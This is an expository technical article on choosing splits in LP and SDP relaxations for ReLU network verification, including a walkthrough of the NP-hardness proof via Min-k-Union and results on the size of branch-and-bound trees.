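In the SDP, the box constraint keeps each input's vector Xₖ inside a ball whose diameter runs from lₖe to uₖe. Here lₖ and uₖ are the ends of the input's range, and e is again the vector for the number 1. Cutting the range gives two smaller balls inside the original. Any solution the SDP allows on either part was therefore allowed before the split, so the SDP's value can't rise (Anderson and colleagues, Proposition 11).

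The SDP's error comes from Xₖ pointing away from e. A smaller ball limits how far it can do so, but does not make the ReLU constraints exact. In the two-neuron example, the SDP value of 2.41 came from X₁ = e and a unit vector X₂ perpendicular to e. Cutting x₂ at 0 limits the perpendicular part of X₂ to at most ½, which lowers the value to about 2.19 on both halves, calculated numerically. Cutting x₁ at 0 leaves the value at 2.41, because the half with x₁ between 0 and 1 still allows X₁ = e and puts no new limit on X₂.

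Neuron splits can work for the SDP too, but the verifier must replace each ReLU by its linear piece as well as add the sign conditions. The sign conditions alone do not exclude the solution above, because both preactivations are 1 and so already non-negative. If the SDP includes the triangle's upper line, the replacement happens automatically, because z ≤ v and z ≥ v together give z = v.

### Why the SDP's cuts should be equal

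Anderson and colleagues choose where to cut an input coordinate by minimising their bound on the rank-1 gap, which measures how far an SDP solution is from describing one actual input. To compute the bound for a partition, they take each coordinate's largest width in any part, square it, add up the squares and divide by four.

If we cut one input of total width w into p intervals, their widths add up to at least w, so the largest is at least w/p. Equal intervals achieve exactly w/p, so no other cut of that input into p intervals gives a smaller bound (Theorem 16). For an input between −1 and 1, a cut at 0 lowers its contribution from 1 to 0.25, while a cut at ½ leaves an interval of width 1.5 and lowers it only to 0.56.

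The theorem minimises a bound on the relaxation error rather than the error itself. In the two-neuron example, halving either input lowers the bound from 2 to 1.25, but only halving x₂ improves the SDP value. Anderson and colleagues also note that the best partition may not follow the coordinate axes, and they leave finding it as an open problem.

Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (2023), trace the SDP's error to one equation per neuron, s = t², where t is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs and output. They relax the equation to the region between the parabola and the straight line joining its ends over the interval for t. The line is at most a quarter of the interval's squared width above the parabola, so halving the interval quarters the greatest gap. They prove that their branch-and-bound method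 can, in principle, converge to the true value.

### How much one split gains

In their 2020 conference paper, Anderson and colleagues tested single-neuron splits on an iris flower classifier with four inputs, one layer and three outputs. The unsplit LP certified none of the ten inputs. Splitting on the best of the three neurons certified all ten, while splitting on the worst left the LP value unchanged. Solving two LPs took 0.48 seconds on average, compared with 0.26 for one.

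One split does much less in a deep network. The later paper gives results for random networks with five inputs and ten neurons in each hidden layer. The LP is split on one neuron and the SDP on one input:

| Hidden layers | LP | LP after one split | SDP | SDP after one split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.16 | 7.03 | 4.70 | 4.65 |
| 2 | 46.29 | 44.89 | 2.42 | 1.94 |
| 3 | 626.96 | 626.96 | 36.29 | 34.36 |
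| 6 | 326,743.55 | 326,743.34 | 3,245.41 | 3,050.69 |

The SDP values are valid upper bounds, so at least 99% of the LP value in the last row is relaxation error. One split removes almost none of it, because fixing one neuron leaves dozens of other triangles in place, and their errors still build up from layer to layer. Halving one of only five inputs can affect every neuron, so the SDP has an advantage in this comparison that is unrelated to the relaxation.

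That advantage disappears as the number of inputs grows. In two-layer networks with normally distributed weights, one cut improved the SDP value by 11.9% with five inputs but by only 0.03% with 100. Similarly, halving one of d equally wide inputs lowers the rank-1 gap bound by a fraction 3/(4d), which is 15% for five inputs and 0.75% for 100.

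## Why is choosing the best set of neurons to split NP-hard?

Splitting on every unstable neuron removes the LP's error but can create far too many parts, so a verifier can usually split on only a few. If it has time to solve about a thousand LPs, it can split on ten neurons, which gives up to 1,024 parts. But a layer of 100 neurons has about 17 trillion possible sets of ten.

Anderson and colleagues prove that finding the best set of neurons to split is NP-hard (Proposition 10). They convert a known NP-hard problem about overlapping sets into a network, so that the best neurons to split give the solution to that problem.

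### The exact problem

The verifier is given:

- a ReLU network, an input set and an objective c
- valid preactivation bounds for every neuron
- a number s

The problem is to choose s neurons in the first layer that make the partition's value as small as possible. On each part, the LP treats the chosen neurons exactly. Every other neuron keeps its triangle relaxation, with the same preactivation bounds as before the split.

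The network's true value does not depend on how we divide the input set, so the choice with the smallest partition value also has the smallest relaxation error.

### Min-k-Union

The known problem is *Min-k-Union*. Given a collection of n sets and a number k, choose k of the sets so that their union has as few elements as possible. The following four sets, with k = 2, will serve as an example:

{1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6, 7}.

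The best choice is the two identical sets, whose union has three elements. The union of the two small sets has four elements, and the union of one small set and one of the identical sets has five. Choosing the smallest sets is a mistake here because the larger ones overlap completely.

*Local Centrality Minimization with Quality Guarantees* (2024) credits the proof that Min-k-Union is NP-hard to Vinterbo, in a 2004 paper on privacy. The problem is hard even if every set has only two elements, because solving it would also solve the NP-complete problem Clique. Consider the earlier example of Clique, finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Let each friendship be a set containing the two friends, and let k be 44,850, the number of pairs among 300 people. Any 299 users have at most 44,551 friendships among themselves, so 44,850 friendships always involve at least 300 users.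 They involve exactly 300 only if every pair of those users are friends. The smallest union therefore contains 300 users exactly when such a group exists.

### Turning the sets into a network

Let m be the number of different elements in the sets. Anderson and colleagues build a network with three ReLU layers:

1. There is one input for each set, between −1 and 1.
2. The first layer has one neuron for each set, and its preactivation is simply that set's input.
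3. The second layer has one neuron for each element. Its preactivation is the sum of the first-layer outputs for the sets that contain the element, so every weight is 1 or 0.
4. The third layer also has one neuron for each element, and its preactivation is the second-layer output for that element.
5. The objective is the sum of the third layer's outputs.

In the example, this gives four inputs, four first-layer neurons and seven neurons in each of the other layers. The second-layer neuron for element 1 sums the outputs of the first two first-layer neurons, and the neuron for element 4 receives only the output of the third.

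No weight in this network is negative, so raising an input never lowers the output, and the maximum occurs when every input is 1. The network's output for each element is then r, the number of sets that contain it. Adding up r over all the elements counts every set's members once, so the true value is R, the total size of the sets. In the example, R = 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10.

The remaining ingredient is the preactivation bounds, which the proof deliberately makes wider than necessary:

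| Layer | Actual range | Bounds in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| First | −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 |
| Second | 0 to r | −1.5r to 1.5r |
| Third | 0 to r | −(1.25r + 1/8) to 1.25r + 1/8 |

These bounds are valid but not tight, and the construction relies on their being loose. Since each lower bound is minus the upper bound u, the upper line of every triangle has the simple form

z ≤ (v + u)/2.

The construction takes polynomial time. It has n + 2m neurons and requires computing only the number of sets that contain each element.

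### The value when every first-layer neuron is split

Start with the partition that splits on all n first-layer neurons. The part that matters is the one where every input is at least 0, because it contains the input with every coordinate equal to 1, and no other part allows a higher value. The calculation for one element, which r sets contain, goes as follows:

1. The first layer is exact, so each of its outputs is 1.
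2. The second-layer preactivation is r. The triangle's upper line allows an output of (r + 1.5r)/2 = 1.25r.
3. The third-layer preactivation is therefore 1.25r, and the upper line allows an output of (1.25r + 1.25r + 1/8)/2 = 1.25r + 1/16.

Summing over all m elements gives an LP value of 1.25R + m/16. For the four sets, this is 12.5 + 7/16 = 12.9375, compared with a true value of 10. An error of 2.9375 remains even though the first layer is exact, because the second and third layers still use triangle relaxations. Splits in the first layer cannot reduce the error further.

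### What changes when k neurons are left unsplit

If we split on only s = n − k of the first-layer neurons, the LP still uses the triangle relaxation for each of the other k. At an input of 1, the triangle's upper line allows an output of up to (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, while the exact output is 1.

If none of the k unsplit sets contains an element, that element's second-layer neuron receives outputs only from split neurons, so its third-layer output is still at most 1.25r + 1/16.

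Suppose instead that t of the unsplit sets contain the element, where t is at least 1. Let each of their neurons output 1.25:

1. The second-layer preactivation rises from r to r + t/4.
2. The upper line now allows an output of up to (r + t/4 + 1.5r)/2 = 1.25r + t/8.
3. This is at least 1.25r + 1/8, the upper bound on the third layer's preactivation. The LP can therefore set the second-layer output to exactly this bound.
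4. At the upper bound, the third layer's triangle comes to a point, and the output equals the preactivation, 1.25r + 1/8.

The LP cannot reach a higher value for this element because no point in the third layer's triangle has a preactivation or an output above the upper bound.

The proof uses an output of 1.25 rather than the maximum of 1.5 because 1.5 can violate a later constraint. If all r sets containing an element are unsplit, outputs of 1.5 make the second-layer preactivation 1.5r, and the second-layer output must be at least that large. But 1.5r is greater than 1.25r + 1/8 for every r ≥ 1, so the third layer would have no valid output. Outputs of 1.25 avoid this because they keep the preactivation at or below 1.25r. An output below 1.25 would be too low to reach the third layer's upper bound when only one unsplit set contains the element.

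Leaving neurons unsplit therefore adds exactly 1/16 for every element that at least one unsplit set contains. The value of the partition is

1.25R + m/16 + (size of the union of the k unsplit sets)/16.

R and m are the same for every choice, so the verifier minimises the partition's value by finding the k sets with the smallest union and splitting on all the others. This is Min-k-Union, so a polynomial-time method for choosing the best splits would give one for Min-k-Union. Anderson and colleagues end their proof by calling this a contradiction, but it is one only if P ≠ NP.

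### How the third layer turns a sum into a union

The third layer looks redundant, since it just copies the second layer's outputs. Without it, however, the problem on these networks would be easy.

Suppose the objective were the sum of the second layer's outputs. No third-layer bound would apply, so each unsplit neuron could output 1.5. An element in t unsplit sets would then have a second-layer output of (r + t/2 + 1.5r)/2 = 1.25r + t/4. The extra t/4 counts an element once for each unsplit set that contains it, so its sum over all elements is a quarter of the total size of the unsplit sets. We could minimise this sum by sorting the sets by size and leaving the k smallest unsplit.

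The third layer limits what each element can add. When all its sets are split, its third-layer preactivation is 1/8 below the upper bound. A single unsplit set is enough to use up that 1/8, and further unsplit sets have no effect. The table shows this for element 1 of the example, which belongs to both of the large sets:

| Large sets left unsplit | Highest second-layer output before the cap | Output after the cap | Third-layer output |
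|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5625 |
| One | 2.625 | 2.625 | 2.625 |
| Both | 2.75 | 2.625 | 2.625 |

Here the cap is the third layer's upper bound of 2.625, and each unsplit neuron outputs 1.25. The first unsplit set has a relaxation error of 0.0625 (1/16), and the second has none.

The overlap between two neurons therefore matters, and scoring each neuron separately can't capture it. Anderson and colleagues introduce their result by comparing the triangles to the sets in Min-k-Union, and describe the aim as leaving the smallest triangles unsplit. In the construction, though, every first-layer triangle has the same bounds and size, and the neurons differ only in which later neurons they feed into.

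*Local Centrality Minimization with Quality Guarantees* uses a similar construction in a problem about social networks. The task is to delete a fixed number of links into a target person to make that person less central. Centrality is measured by harmonic centrality, the sum of 1 divided by the distance to the target over everyone who can reach the target. In the proof, each set has a node that links to the target, and each element has a node that links to the sets containing it. An element's node adds ½ if at least one of those sets still links to the target, and nothing otherwise. Extra routes of the same length do not count, so the elements' total is again proportional to the size of a union.

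### The four-set example

With k = 2, the verifier splits on two of the four neurons. There are three kinds of choice:

| Sets left unsplit | Sets split | Size of the union | Partition's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | all four | 0 | 12.9375 |
| {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 3} | both small sets | 3 | 13.125 |
| {4, 5} and {6, 7} | both large sets | 4 | 13.1875 |
| One large and one small | one large and one small | 5 | 13.25 |
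| All four | none | 7 | 13.375 |

The table includes the rows for none and all four for comparison. Splitting on the neurons for {4, 5} and {6, 7} is best, with a relaxation error of 3.125, compared with 3.25 for the worst pair. The differences are small relative to the error itself, but the NP-hard problem is to find the exact minimum.

### Why scoring neurons one at a time fails

A natural shortcut is to score each neuron and split the s highest-scoring neurons. On this network, the result depends on how we define the score.

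One definition of a neuron's score is how much worse the value gets when only that neuron is left unsplit. The score is 3/16 for a large set and 2/16 for a small one, so the verifier splits on both large sets and leaves the small ones unsplit. This gives a value of 13.1875, which is worse than the achievable 13.125. Elements 1, 2 and 3 add to the score of each large set, even though leaving both large sets unsplit worsens the value no more than leaving one unsplit.

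We could instead score each neuron by how much splitting on it alone improves the original LP. A verifier would measure something close to this in practice, because it starts with no neurons split. Splitting on one of the large sets leaves the LP value at 13.375, because the other large set still contains the same elements. Splitting on {4, 5} lowers it to 13.25, and so does splitting on {6, 7}. Choosing by these scores gives the small sets, which is the right answer.

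However, this second score fails on a slightly different collection:

{1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 3}, {4}, {5}.

With k = 2, the best choice is to split on the two large sets, which leaves {4} and {5} unsplit, with a union of two elements. But splitting on either large set alone again gains nothing, while splitting on {4} or {5} gains 1/16. Choosing by score therefore means splitting on {4} and {5}, which leaves a union of three elements. The two-neuron example had the same difficulty, since neither split helped on its own but the two together removed the whole error.

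Trying both scores and keeping the better result does not solve the problem either. Take six sets and k = 2, so that the verifier can split on four neurons:

| Set | Cost of leaving only this set unsplit | Gain from splitting only this set |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 4/16 | 1/16 |
| {1, 2, 3, 5} | 4/16 | 1/16 |
| {6, 7, 8} | 3/16 | 3/16 |
| {9, 10, 11} | 3/16 | 3/16 |
| {12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17} | 6/16 | 0 |
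| {12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17} | 6/16 | 0 |

Choosing by cost scores leaves the two three-element sets unsplit, and choosing by gain scores leaves the two six-element sets unsplit. The union of each pair has six elements. The best pair is {1, 2, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 5}, whose union has only five. Recomputing the scores after every choice leads to the same two wrong pairs.

These examples are small enough to solve by checking every pair, and a better scoring rule could get all of them right. But the NP-hardness proof implies that no polynomial-time rule can be right on every collection unless P = NP.

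### Hard to choose, but easy to verify

The networks in this proof are trivial to verify exactly, so the hardness of choosing splits does not come only from the hardness of exact verification. The true value is always R, reached when every input coordinate equals 1. A verifier could find this by checking that no weight is negative and running the network once.

The verifier would have to search among the possible sets of splits even if it could evaluate any set instantly, so the difficulty doesn't come from the number of LPs either. In general, finding the value of a partition with s splits can mean solving 2ˢ LPs, but on these networks we know in advance which part has the largest value, and the formula gives that value once we have counted the union.

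As an example of the whole chain of reductions, take four people, A, B, C and D, with the friendships AB, AC, BC and CD. We want to know whether three of them are all friends with one another. Each friendship becomes a set and therefore a first-layer neuron, and each person becomes an element. Three mutual friends have three friendships among them, so k = 3 and the verifier may make only one split.

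Here R = 8 and m = 4, so the LP value with everything split is 10.25. Splitting only on CD leaves three unsplit friendships, which involve only A, B and C, and gives a value of 10.25 + 3/16 = 10.4375. Any other single split leaves friendships that involve all four people and gives 10.5. The best split therefore identifies the three friends. On a large social network, a fast method for choosing splits would find groups of 300 in the same way.

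### Can a fast method get close to the smallest union?

Some NP-hard problems have fast methods that always get close to the best answer. *Minimizing the Union* (Chlamtáč, Dinitz and Makarychev, 2016) compares Min-k-Union with the opposite problem, Maximum Coverage, which involves choosing k sets with the largest union. A polynomial-time method for Maximum Coverage always covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum.

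Min-k-Union appears to be much harder to approximate. The best guarantee Chlamtáč and colleagues prove for a polynomial-time method is a union at most about n^(1/4) times the size of the smallest, where n is the number of sets. Ignoring constants, that is 10 times the size for 10,000 sets. They also show that a substantially better guarantee would contradict a conjecture about random collections of small sets. Under this conjecture, no polynomial-time method can reliably distinguish a purely random collection from one with an unusually dense group hidden in it, if the group's density is below a certain threshold.

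Standard relaxations do not get around this. Chlamtáč and colleagues prove that the basic SDP relaxation can be wrong by a factor of roughly √n, which is worse than their own method's guarantee. Their proof does not depend on the conjecture, unlike the n^(1/4) limit for all fast methods, but it applies only to that SDP.

When every set has two elements, as in the friendship example, the problem is called Smallest k-Edge Subgraph and has been studied in its own right. *Approximation and Inapproximability of Non-Preemptive Dial-a-Ride* (2026) summarises the known results. For p people, a polynomial-time method gets within a factor of about p^0.17 of the optimum. Any method that achieved a factor α would also give one with a factor of about α² for the better-known problem of choosing a fixed number of people with as many friendships among them as possible. The paper lists a guarantee of about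 p^(1/4) for that problem, so a factor below p^(1/8) for Smallest k-Edge Subgraph would improve on it.

When choosing splits, these factors apply to the amount by which the partition's value exceeds the fully split LP value. On the networks in the proof, this excess is exactly 1/16 of the size of the union, so a method that always kept the excess within a factor of 2 of the smallest possible would also approximate Min-k-Union within a factor of 2. But the excess is only part of the total relaxation error, as the four-set example showed.

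The problem is hard partly because the number of sets is fixed. Chlamtáč and colleagues point out that if we may choose any number of sets, and want the fewest elements in their union per set chosen, a polynomial-time method finds the exact optimum. In the four-set example, the optimum is the two identical sets, with 3/2 = 1.5 elements per set, compared with 2 for a small set on its own and 7/4 = 1.75 for all four. This is also the best choice for k = 2, but not for k = 1, where the best choice is a small set. Because the method chooses the number of sets itself, a verifier with a fixed budget of splits can't rely on it.

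A similar result was already known for logic solvers. The DPLL method decides whether a formula is satisfiable by repeatedly choosing a variable, trying it as true or false, and simplifying what remains. Liberatore (2018), in *Results on DPLL and Resolution*, proves that making the optimal choice is NP-hard, and harder still if the solver may branch on only some of the variables. Liberatore's result concerns the best next choice in a complete search, while Proposition 10 concerns the best bound from a fixed number of splits.

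## What does the hardness result cover, and what does it not?

Proposition 10 shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always choose the s first-layer neurons whose splits give the smallest LP value. How much this matters for a verifier depends on how many splits it can make, how tight its preactivation bounds are, and whether it needs the best choice or only a good one.

### The number of splits has to grow

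A verifier that may split on only one neuron can simply try them all. Each split gives two parts, so a layer of n neurons takes 2n LPs. For s splits, there are C(n, s) choices with up to 2ˢ parts each. In a layer of 100 neurons, this gives:

| Splits | Choices | LPs to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 19,800 |
| 3 | 161,700 | about 1.3 million |
| 10 | about 1.7 × 10¹³ | about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |

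For any fixed s, the number of LPs grows no faster than a fixed power of n, so finding the best choice takes polynomial time. The problem can be NP-hard only if s grows with the network.

In *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, an early draft of the paper, Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021) say they prove that it is NP-hard to compute "the two-part partition that minimizes the actual LP relaxation error". If the cut has to follow one of the neurons, a two-part partition splits only one neuron, and solving 2n LPs is enough to find the best split. The published version correctly states Proposition 10 for a set of neurons, but an earlier passage still describes choosing a single neuron as NP-hard. If the cut may go anywhere, there are infinitely many choices, and Proposition 10 doesn't cover that problem.

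For the problem to be NP-hard, s probably has to grow faster than log₂ n. A verifier that can solve about n LPs can make about log₂ n splits, which is 10 for a layer of 1,000 neurons. Trying every choice of splits then takes roughly n^(log₂ n) LPs, which is far too many in practice but grows much more slowly than an exponential. If the problem were NP-hard with so few splits, every problem in NP would have an algorithm with this kind of running time, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

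The problem remains NP-hard if s grows like any fixed power of n, even n^0.01. To show this, we can add many copies of a set containing one new element to a Min-k-Union problem, using more copies than there are splits. At least one copy always stays unsplit, so the new element is always in the union, and leaving the other copies unsplit adds nothing to it. The best splits are therefore the same as before, but the network is much larger compared with s.

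### The proof needs loose bounds

With tight bounds instead of the proof's loose ones, the same network has no relaxation error. The preactivations in its second and third layers range from 0 to r, so those neurons are stable and the LP represents them exactly. The first-layer neurons are still unstable, but at an input of 1 their triangles narrow to a single point, so the only output allowed is the true one, 1. The LP value therefore equals the true value, R, before any splits. In the four-set example, it falls from 13.375 to 10, and every choice of neurons to split is equally good.

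Interval arithmetic, the simplest bounding method, is enough to find these tight bounds. Because no weight in the network is negative, adding up the largest possible inputs to a neuron gives a value that the neuron can reach. The hard problem would therefore arise only if a verifier used looser bounds than interval arithmetic gives.

The proof still holds, because the problem it addresses allows any valid bounds. But Anderson and colleagues assume tight bounds when they set up the LP, and their proof does not show that choosing splits is hard under that assumption. There does not seem to be a published proof that does.

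### On these networks, every choice is nearly the best

Subtracting the true value R from the value of a partition gives its relaxation error:

R/4 + m/16 + (size of the union of the unsplit sets)/16.

Only the last term depends on the choice, and it is at most m/16 because there are m elements. Every element belongs to at least one set, so R is at least m and the other two terms add up to at least 5m/16. The error of the worst choice is therefore at most 6/5 times that of the best.

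In the four-set example, the ratio is only 3.25/3.125 = 1.04. It is close to 6/5 when the sets are {1} and {2, 3, …, 100} and the verifier can split on only one of them. Splitting on the large set leaves an error of 31.3, and splitting on the small one leaves 37.4. A verifier that chose neurons at random would always be within 20% of the best error on these networks, so the proof rules out a fast method for finding the exact optimum but not for finding a good approximation.

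The excess over the fully split value is a stricter measure, and it is as hard to approximate as Min-k-Union. The limit of about n^(1/4) for fast methods rests on a conjecture, but Chlamtáč and colleagues support it with an unconditional result. They prove that the Sherali–Adams hierarchy, a standard way of tightening an LP in successive rounds, can still give a bound on the smallest union that is wrong by a factor of nearly n^(1/4), even if the number of rounds grows slowly with n.

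### A hard case with tight bounds

A different network shows that choosing splits is hard even with tight bounds, and even if the verifier will accept a choice far from the best. It has one hidden layer, made of two blocks that share no inputs:

- The 3-SAT block is the network built earlier from a logic formula. Its LP error is 0 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 1 if it is not. Let N be the number of unstable neurons in the block. Splitting on all of them removes the error.
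- The duplicate block has N pairs of neurons. Each pair has its own input y between −1 and 1 and computes a small multiple of ReLU(y) − ReLU(y). The true value of this is 0, but the LP value is slightly higher. One split per pair removes the error. We can choose the weights so that the errors of all the pairs add up to 0.01.

The verifier may make N splits, which is enough to deal with either block but not both. Since the blocks share no inputs, their errors simply add. For the smallest unsatisfiable formula, which has all eight clauses on three variables, and for the same formula with one clause removed, the remaining errors are:

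| Formula | N | Error after splitting the 3-SAT block | Error after splitting the duplicate block |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight clauses (unsatisfiable) | 11 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Seven clauses (satisfiable) | 10 | 0.01 | 0 |

Suppose a fast method always chose splits whose error was less than 100 times the smallest possible. For a satisfiable formula, the smallest error is 0, so the method would have to use every split on the duplicate block. For an unsatisfiable formula, splitting only there would leave an error of at least 1, when 0.01 is possible, so the method would have to split at least one neuron in the 3-SAT block. We could then tell whether the formula was satisfiable by looking at which neurons the method chose. The same argument works for any larger factor if 0.01 is replaced with a small enough number.

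Interval arithmetic gives tight bounds here too, because every neuron is in the first layer. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an error within any constant factor of the minimum, even with tight bounds and a single hidden layer.

This network is hard to verify because deciding whether splitting the 3-SAT block is worthwhile requires determining whether the block has any relaxation error, which is itself NP-hard. In the networks of Proposition 10, by contrast, the only difficulty is searching among the choices. Whether that search can be hard with tight bounds appears to be an open question.

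### Checking a choice can be hard too

The yes-or-no version of the problem is to decide whether some set of s neurons gives a partition value of at most t. The natural proof of a "yes" is such a set, but checking it can mean solving 2ˢ LPs. Showing that a proposed set fails is easier, since one part with a value above t is enough.

The question therefore has the form "is there a set of neurons such that, for all parts, the LP value is at most t?" Problems of this form, where the final condition can be checked in polynomial time, make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The first level contains NP, whose problems have an "is there" condition but no "for all" condition.

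The problem is probably not in NP. If a network has one hidden layer and the verifier may split on every neuron, the partition's value equals the true value, and the question becomes whether the network is safe. If the problem were in NP, every safe network would have a short proof of safety, which would imply NP = coNP. NP-hardness is only a lower bound on the problem's difficulty, and Proposition 10 does not settle whether the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

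### The SDP

Proposition 10 applies only to the LP. Anderson and colleagues do not prove that choosing the best coordinate cuts for the SDP is hard. If the number of cuts is fixed and each one halves a coordinate, a verifier can again try every choice in polynomial time.

If the verifier splits on neurons instead, we can use the network with a 3-SAT block and a duplicate block to show that choosing which neurons to split is hard for the SDP too. For every formula, the basic SDP gives the 3-SAT block the same value as the LP, and a direct calculation shows that the two also have the same error on each duplicate pair. This argument doesn't apply to coordinate cuts, because a finite number of them may not remove the SDP's error.

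### The smallest search tree

In Proposition 10, the verifier chooses one set of neurons and splits on all of them in every branch. Branch-and-bound can split on different neurons in different branches, and its aim is also different. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes the ideal splitting procedure as the one that minimises the total time spent computing bounds, which is roughly proportional to the number of subproblems. The aim is therefore to find a small tree of subproblems that settles the query.

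The closest hardness results come from work on logic solvers and integer programming. Liberatore's result about DPLL solvers is stronger than NP-hardness. It shows that choosing the first variable of the smallest possible tree is at least as hard as every problem that a polynomial-time algorithm could solve with instant answers to logarithmically many NP questions. These problems include all of NP and coNP.

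Liberatore proves that the choice is NP^PP-hard if the solver may branch on only some of the variables, much as Proposition 10 allows splits only in the first layer. NP^PP contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could instantly tell whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a given formula.

*On the Complexity of Finding Shortest Variable Disjunction Branch-and-Bound Proofs* shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can approximate the size of an integer program's smallest branch-and-bound tree within a factor of 2^((½ − ε)n), for any ε above 0. When n = 40 and ε is small, that factor is about a million. In the exact encoding of a ReLU network, branching on a neuron's 0-or-1 variable is the same as splitting on the neuron. But the theorem is about integer programs in general, and those that come from networks could be easier.

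A small tree is somewhat easier to find than these results suggest. *Sub-Exponential Lower Bounds for Branch-and-Bound with General Disjunctions via Interpolation* (2023) mentions an earlier proof that branch-and-bound on single variables is "quasi-automatizable", meaning that some method finds a tree in time quasi-polynomial in the size of the smallest one. The usual argument is that one side of the first split in the smallest tree has less than half of the nodes, so a search can try every possible first split and give one side only half the node budget. With n variables and a smallest tree of S nodes, this takes very roughly n^(log₂ S) steps. For 100 variables and 1,000 nodes, that is about 10²⁰ steps, so the method is only of theoretical interest.

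### Better bounds do not always mean smaller trees

One way to try to keep a verifier's tree small is to choose the split that improves the bound most. Integer programming solvers have a similar rule called strong branching, which solves the LPs on both sides of every candidate split and scores the candidate by how much the two bounds improve. *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut* (Cheng and Basu, 2026) cites a proof by Dey and colleagues that strong branching can produce a tree exponentially larger than the smallest one.

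Cheng and Basu also show that a very small change in the scores can make the search tree exponentially larger. They construct problems on which strong branching needs at most 2n + 1 nodes, while a rule whose scores differ by an arbitrarily small amount needs at least 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. For n = 20, that is at most 41 nodes compared with more than two million. These are worst cases, and Cheng and Basu say they do not contradict the success of such rules on more structured problems.

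Even a tighter relaxation can lead to a larger tree. Shah, Dey and Molinaro (2024), in *Non-Monotonicity of Branching Rules with respect to Linear Relaxations*, prove this for every rule that branches only on variables with fractional values in the LP's solution. In their smallest example, four variables must each be 0 or 1, and the search has to prove that no solution exists:

- With the looser relaxation, the LP's solution has x₄ = ½, so the rule branches on x₄. This happens to be a good choice. If x₄ = 0, branching on x₁ finishes the proof, and if x₄ = 1, only x₂ and x₃ remain. The tree has 11 nodes.
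- The tighter relaxation excludes that solution, and x₄ is never fractional. The rule has to branch on the other three variables in every combination, which takes 15 nodes.

The 11-node tree would also work with the tighter relaxation, so the smallest tree is no larger than before. The rule no longer produces that tree because it never branches on x₄ under the tighter relaxation.

The increase can be much larger. Shah and colleagues combine n copies of a problem with two variables, x and y, whose true maximum is 6. Adding one valid inequality lowers the LP value from 7.9 to 6.75 per copy, but it also makes strong branching choose x instead of y. Branching on x leaves two open cases per copy instead of one, so the number of cases multiplies from copy to copy. For n = 180, the inequality increases the size of the tree from at most 721 nodes to at least 6.3 million.

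In experiments on random knapsack problems and a standard benchmark, adding inequalities that closed only a little of the gap between the LP value and the true value changed the search tree's size unpredictably and often increased it, while closing a lot of the gap usually made the tree much smaller. A verifier that adds multi-neuron inequalities before splitting could also end up with a larger tree, although none of these examples comes from a neural network.

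### How far the theorem justifies minimising a bound

Anderson and colleagues use Proposition 10 to justify their way of choosing splits, which minimises an upper bound on the relaxation error instead of the error itself. They call this method "in essence an optimal tractable LP partitioning scheme".

In its basic form, the rule chooses a single neuron in a network with one hidden layer. For n neurons, solving 2n LPs is enough to find the exact optimum, so hardness is not a reason to avoid it in this case. The rule's advantage is speed. For 100 neurons, it computes 100 simple scores and then solves two LPs instead of 200.

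Anderson and colleagues also suggest splitting on several of the best-scoring neurons at once. If the number of splits grows with the network, Proposition 10 does apply, and it is a good reason not to look for a fast method that always finds the best set. But it does not show that minimising their bound is the best alternative, since another fast rule could choose better splits on the networks people verify in practice.

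## How do verifiers choose splits, and how well do the rules work?

Most verifiers score every candidate split and make the one with the best score. Some scores are simple formulas, while others require the verifier to try the split and bound both parts. A score that is quick to compute leaves more time for splitting, but a poor split near the start can double the work that follows.

### The LP rule

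In Theorem 8, Anderson and colleagues choose the neuron whose split does most to lower their worst-case bound on the LP error. Splitting on neuron i raises its lower bound to 0 on the part where the neuron is on, and the worst-case bound falls by

cᵢ⁺ · |lᵢ|(uᵢ − mᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ).

As before, cᵢ⁺ is the coefficient if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and mᵢ is the smaller of uᵢ and ‖wᵢ‖\* · d. The product ‖wᵢ‖\* · d is the most the preactivation can change across the input set.

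This formula can't rank the neurons when the preactivation bounds are tight, as the paper assumes, because every neuron then scores zero. For an unstable neuron, mᵢ equals uᵢ, so the bracket is zero. For a stable neuron, either lᵢ or uᵢ is zero. The score becomes positive only when the bounds are very loose. For example, if a first-layer neuron's preactivation actually ranges from −1 to 1 over a box, its upper bound must exceed 2.

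The experiments use a simpler score:

cᵢ⁺ · (−uᵢlᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ).

This score is the height of the neuron's triangle multiplied by its positive coefficient. Anderson and colleagues present it as an approximation to the first formula for small input sets, but that approximation fails when the bounds are tight. The sharper error bound derived earlier justifies the score better, because that bound is the sum of these scores over all neurons. Splitting on a neuron removes its term from the bound on both parts, and the other terms can't grow. Splitting on the neuron with the highest score therefore removes the largest term.

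The same argument applies to several splits at once. The best s neurons for the sharper bound are the s with the highest scores, so a verifier can pick them without a search. This works because the bound is a plain sum, which ignores the interactions between neurons that make the exact problem NP-hard. In the two-neuron example, both neurons score 1. Splitting on either lowers the sharper bound from 2 to 1, but the actual error stays at 1.

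The rule can also pick the wrong neuron. Suppose x and y each lie between −1 and 1, z₁ = ReLU(x), z₂ and z₃ both equal ReLU(y), and we want to maximise 2z₁ + z₂ − z₃. The true maximum is 2, but the LP value is 2.5. The first neuron has the highest score, 2 × ½ = 1, but it causes none of the error, because x = 1 at the LP optimum and the triangle has no slack there. Splitting on it leaves the LP value at 2.5. Splitting on z₂, which scores only ½, removes the error.

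### The rule in deeper networks

The score needs a coefficient for each neuron, and in a deep network the objective gives coefficients only to the last layer. Algorithm 1 in the paper makes up a substitute for every layer:

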